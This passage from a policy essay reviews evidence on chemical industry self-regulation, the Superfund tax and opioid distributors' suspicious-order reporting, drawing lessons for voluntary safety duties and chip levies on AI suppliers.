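Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

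Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to those companies. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

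*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, a longer period than the earlier study, and used different methods to account for companies having chosen to join. It estimated that taking part raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners stayed out.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that it prevented about 0.7 to 3 accidents a year per 100 plants. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI safety programme might work well at preventing failures that would embarrass the supplier, but badly at preventing harm that would fall mainly on other people.

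King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might work if "informed outsiders" could inspect and punish companies. They compared Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that American reactor operators run to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees had credited the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

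The chemical industry then adopted part of this advice. The Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that the industry was introducing outside verification. From 2005, every member needed a certificate from a third party. King's own account, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, suggests that his research with Lenox influenced the changes.

Yet the certificates made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small effect. But a certifier mostly checks whether a company has sound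 procedures and follows them, and a plant can pass that check without becoming any cleaner. The outside audits in the White House accord on AI could have the same weakness if auditors check paperwork but don't test whether containment holds.

These studies measured pollution and accidents at the members' own plants, so they offer little evidence on whether members improved their customers' conduct. Researchers could measure the results only because the law required factories to report their emissions. Nobody keeps a comparable record of unsafe AI experiments, so a programme among AI suppliers might achieve nothing for years without anyone noticing.

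### Chemicals: a tax

The US government also made chemical and oil companies pay to clean up pollution. In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a fund for contaminated sites. Companies that had contaminated a site remained liable for it, and the fund paid if they had disappeared or gone bankrupt.

Much of Superfund's money came from taxes on crude oil and 42 basic chemicals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), Congress chose the 42 because manufacturers made many other chemicals from them. Taxing a few suppliers was simpler than taxing thousands of products. A company paid for each barrel or tonne, even if it had never spilled anything. From 1986, many large companies in other industries also paid a small extra income tax.

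Critics call the tax unfair because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one, and a company that cleans up its own site pays for both the cleanup and the tax. Supporters answer that the tax collects money from the industries most likely to pollute while companies can still pay, since some will be bankrupt by the time anyone finds the damage. A levy on AI chips would raise the same dispute.

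The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the government had spent the revenue. Taxpayers then provided most of the money, and dozens of sites had to wait for funding. Congress restored the tax on chemicals from July 2022, at double the old rates, and the tax on oil from January 2023. The oil tax is 18 cents a barrel in 2026 and has no expiry date, according to KPMG (2026). That is about 0.26% of the price of a $70 barrel, or two and a half times the rate of a 0.1% levy on chips.

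The restored taxes have raised less than officials expected. Bogardus and Borst (2024), in *Superfund tax shortfall*, reported receipts of about $1.2 billion for the 2024 financial year, less than half the $2.5 billion forecast. The quarterly figures in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* add up to $1.61 billion for 2025, against a forecast of about $2.2 billion. This may be partly because importers have to work out how much of each taxable chemical a product contains. A levy on finished AI chips would be easier to calculate, but covering the chips inside imported servers as well would complicate it.

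The site cleanups faced obstacles other than a lack of money. Susan Bodine, a former head of the government's waste office, told Bogardus and Borst that the programme was holding more money than it spent. A levy for safety research could also leave money unspent if too few people were able to lead the projects.

The companies that pay the tax have kept trying to end it. The American Chemistry Council, as the manufacturers' association is now called, argues that the tax puts American manufacturers at a disadvantage. It spent $22.3 million lobbying on this and other matters in 2024, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Congressional Republicans target Superfund cleanup tax* (2025). In early 2025, Republicans introduced bills to repeal the chemical tax. A bill to repeal the oil tax went to the Senate Finance Committee in February 2026, according to Bennett-Steele's *Lankford backs bill that would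 cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup* (2026).

Superfund is also a rare case of suppliers paying for safety research through a tax. In 1986 Congress allowed officials to spend a small part of the fund on university research into the health effects of hazardous substances and better ways to detect and remove them. The companies had no say over which scientists received the money.

The Superfund tax differs most from a levy on AI chips in its purpose. Superfund dealt mainly with damage that had already happened, at sites inspectors could visit and measure. A chip levy would pay to prevent accidents that may never occur, so its supporters would have more trouble showing voters what the money had achieved.

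### Opioids

American drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Since 1971, federal rules have required distributors to look for suspicious orders of controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers, and report them to the government. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or differs greatly from the customer's normal pattern. This is the closest of all these duties to what critics ask of chip makers.

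The requirement that drug distributors report suspicious orders failed badly. In two years, distributors delivered almost nine million opioid pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. In Colorado, the distributor McKesson handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the US Justice Department.

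The distributors earned money from the orders they were supposed to question, and for years the penalties were too small to remove that incentive. McKesson agreed to pay $13 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017. By then its annual revenue was about $200 billion, so the larger penalty equaled less than seven hours of sales.

Each distributor also saw only its own deliveries. Suppose a pharmacy normally buys 20,000 pills a month and a distributor questions any order above 25,000. The pharmacy could order 20,000 from each of three distributors and receive 60,000 without any of them noticing. A developer could split a training run among compute providers in the same way. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) collected figures from all the distributors, but the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond to the crisis and had made poor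 use of its data.

States and local governments eventually sued the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, accusing them of having "turned a blind eye" to suspiciously large shipments, as Fortune (2021) put it. Opioids had by then contributed to more than 500,000 deaths. The companies said they "strongly dispute the allegations", according to Becker's Hospital Review. They argued that they had delivered legal medicines to licensed pharmacies that were filling licensed doctors' prescriptions. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted much of this defence in one case in 2022, but an appeals court revived that case in October 2025.

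The three companies agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, according to National Opioid Settlements (2024). At least 85% of the money going directly to states and local governments must fund efforts to reduce the opioid epidemic, such as treatment and prevention. By the time the companies confirmed the deal in February 2022, 46 states had joined. MPR News' *4 U.S. companies will pay $26 billion to settle claims* (2022) put the maximum for participating communities at about $19.5 billion. McKesson's share was $7.4 billion, almost 50 times its 2017 penalty.

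The settlement also changed the distributors' duty, with terms that courts can enforce. The distributors must set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their delivery records and lets state regulators see the results. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Billions Secured Through Historic Opioid Litigation Agreements*, the clearinghouse is meant to remove the "blind spots" in each company's own system.

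Order size is a weaker warning sign for AI chips than it was for opioids. A town of 400 people could not need nine million painkillers, so the quantity alone showed that something was wrong. But a developer that orders 50,000 processors may be acting responsibly, and a chip maker would have to ask about its precautions to find out. Opioid deaths also accumulated in local records over years, which gave officials many chances to act, whereas a single AI accident might come without such warning.

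### Which duties made suppliers pay?

The cases differ in whether an outsider could check the duty, whether anyone outside the industry could enforce it, and how much the supplier could see of the end use:

| Suppliers and duty | Checkable duty? | Outside enforcer? | Visible end use? | What suppliers paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vendors, Principles of Conduct | Mostly not | No | Yes | Their own compliance |
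| DNA makers, screening | Partly | Only through research grants | Partly | Checks on orders and customers |
| Chemical makers, Responsible Care | Procedures, not results | No; certifiers from 2005 | Partly | Their own safety programmes |
| Chemical and oil companies, Superfund tax | Yes | Yes, the tax authority | Not needed | Clean-up and some research |
| Opioid distributors, reporting | Yes | Yes, but weak until the lawsuits | Partly | Treatment and prevention |

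Only the Superfund tax and the opioid settlement made suppliers pay large sums towards dealing with harm outside their own businesses. In both cases, a public authority could compel payment. A clear duty was not enough by itself, since opioid distributors had one for decades before they paid much. Being able to see what customers were doing was not enough either. Reactor vendors could see more than any of the other suppliers, but their code did not require them to pay anyone.

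The Superfund tax was based on how many barrels or tonnes a company sold, so inspectors didn't need to know how anyone used them. But such a tax gives a supplier no reason to choose its customers more carefully. Superfund relied on liability for that, by making companies pay for the sites they had contaminated themselves. The opioid settlement both raised money for treatment and imposed stricter checks on future orders, but it came after hundreds of thousands of people had died.
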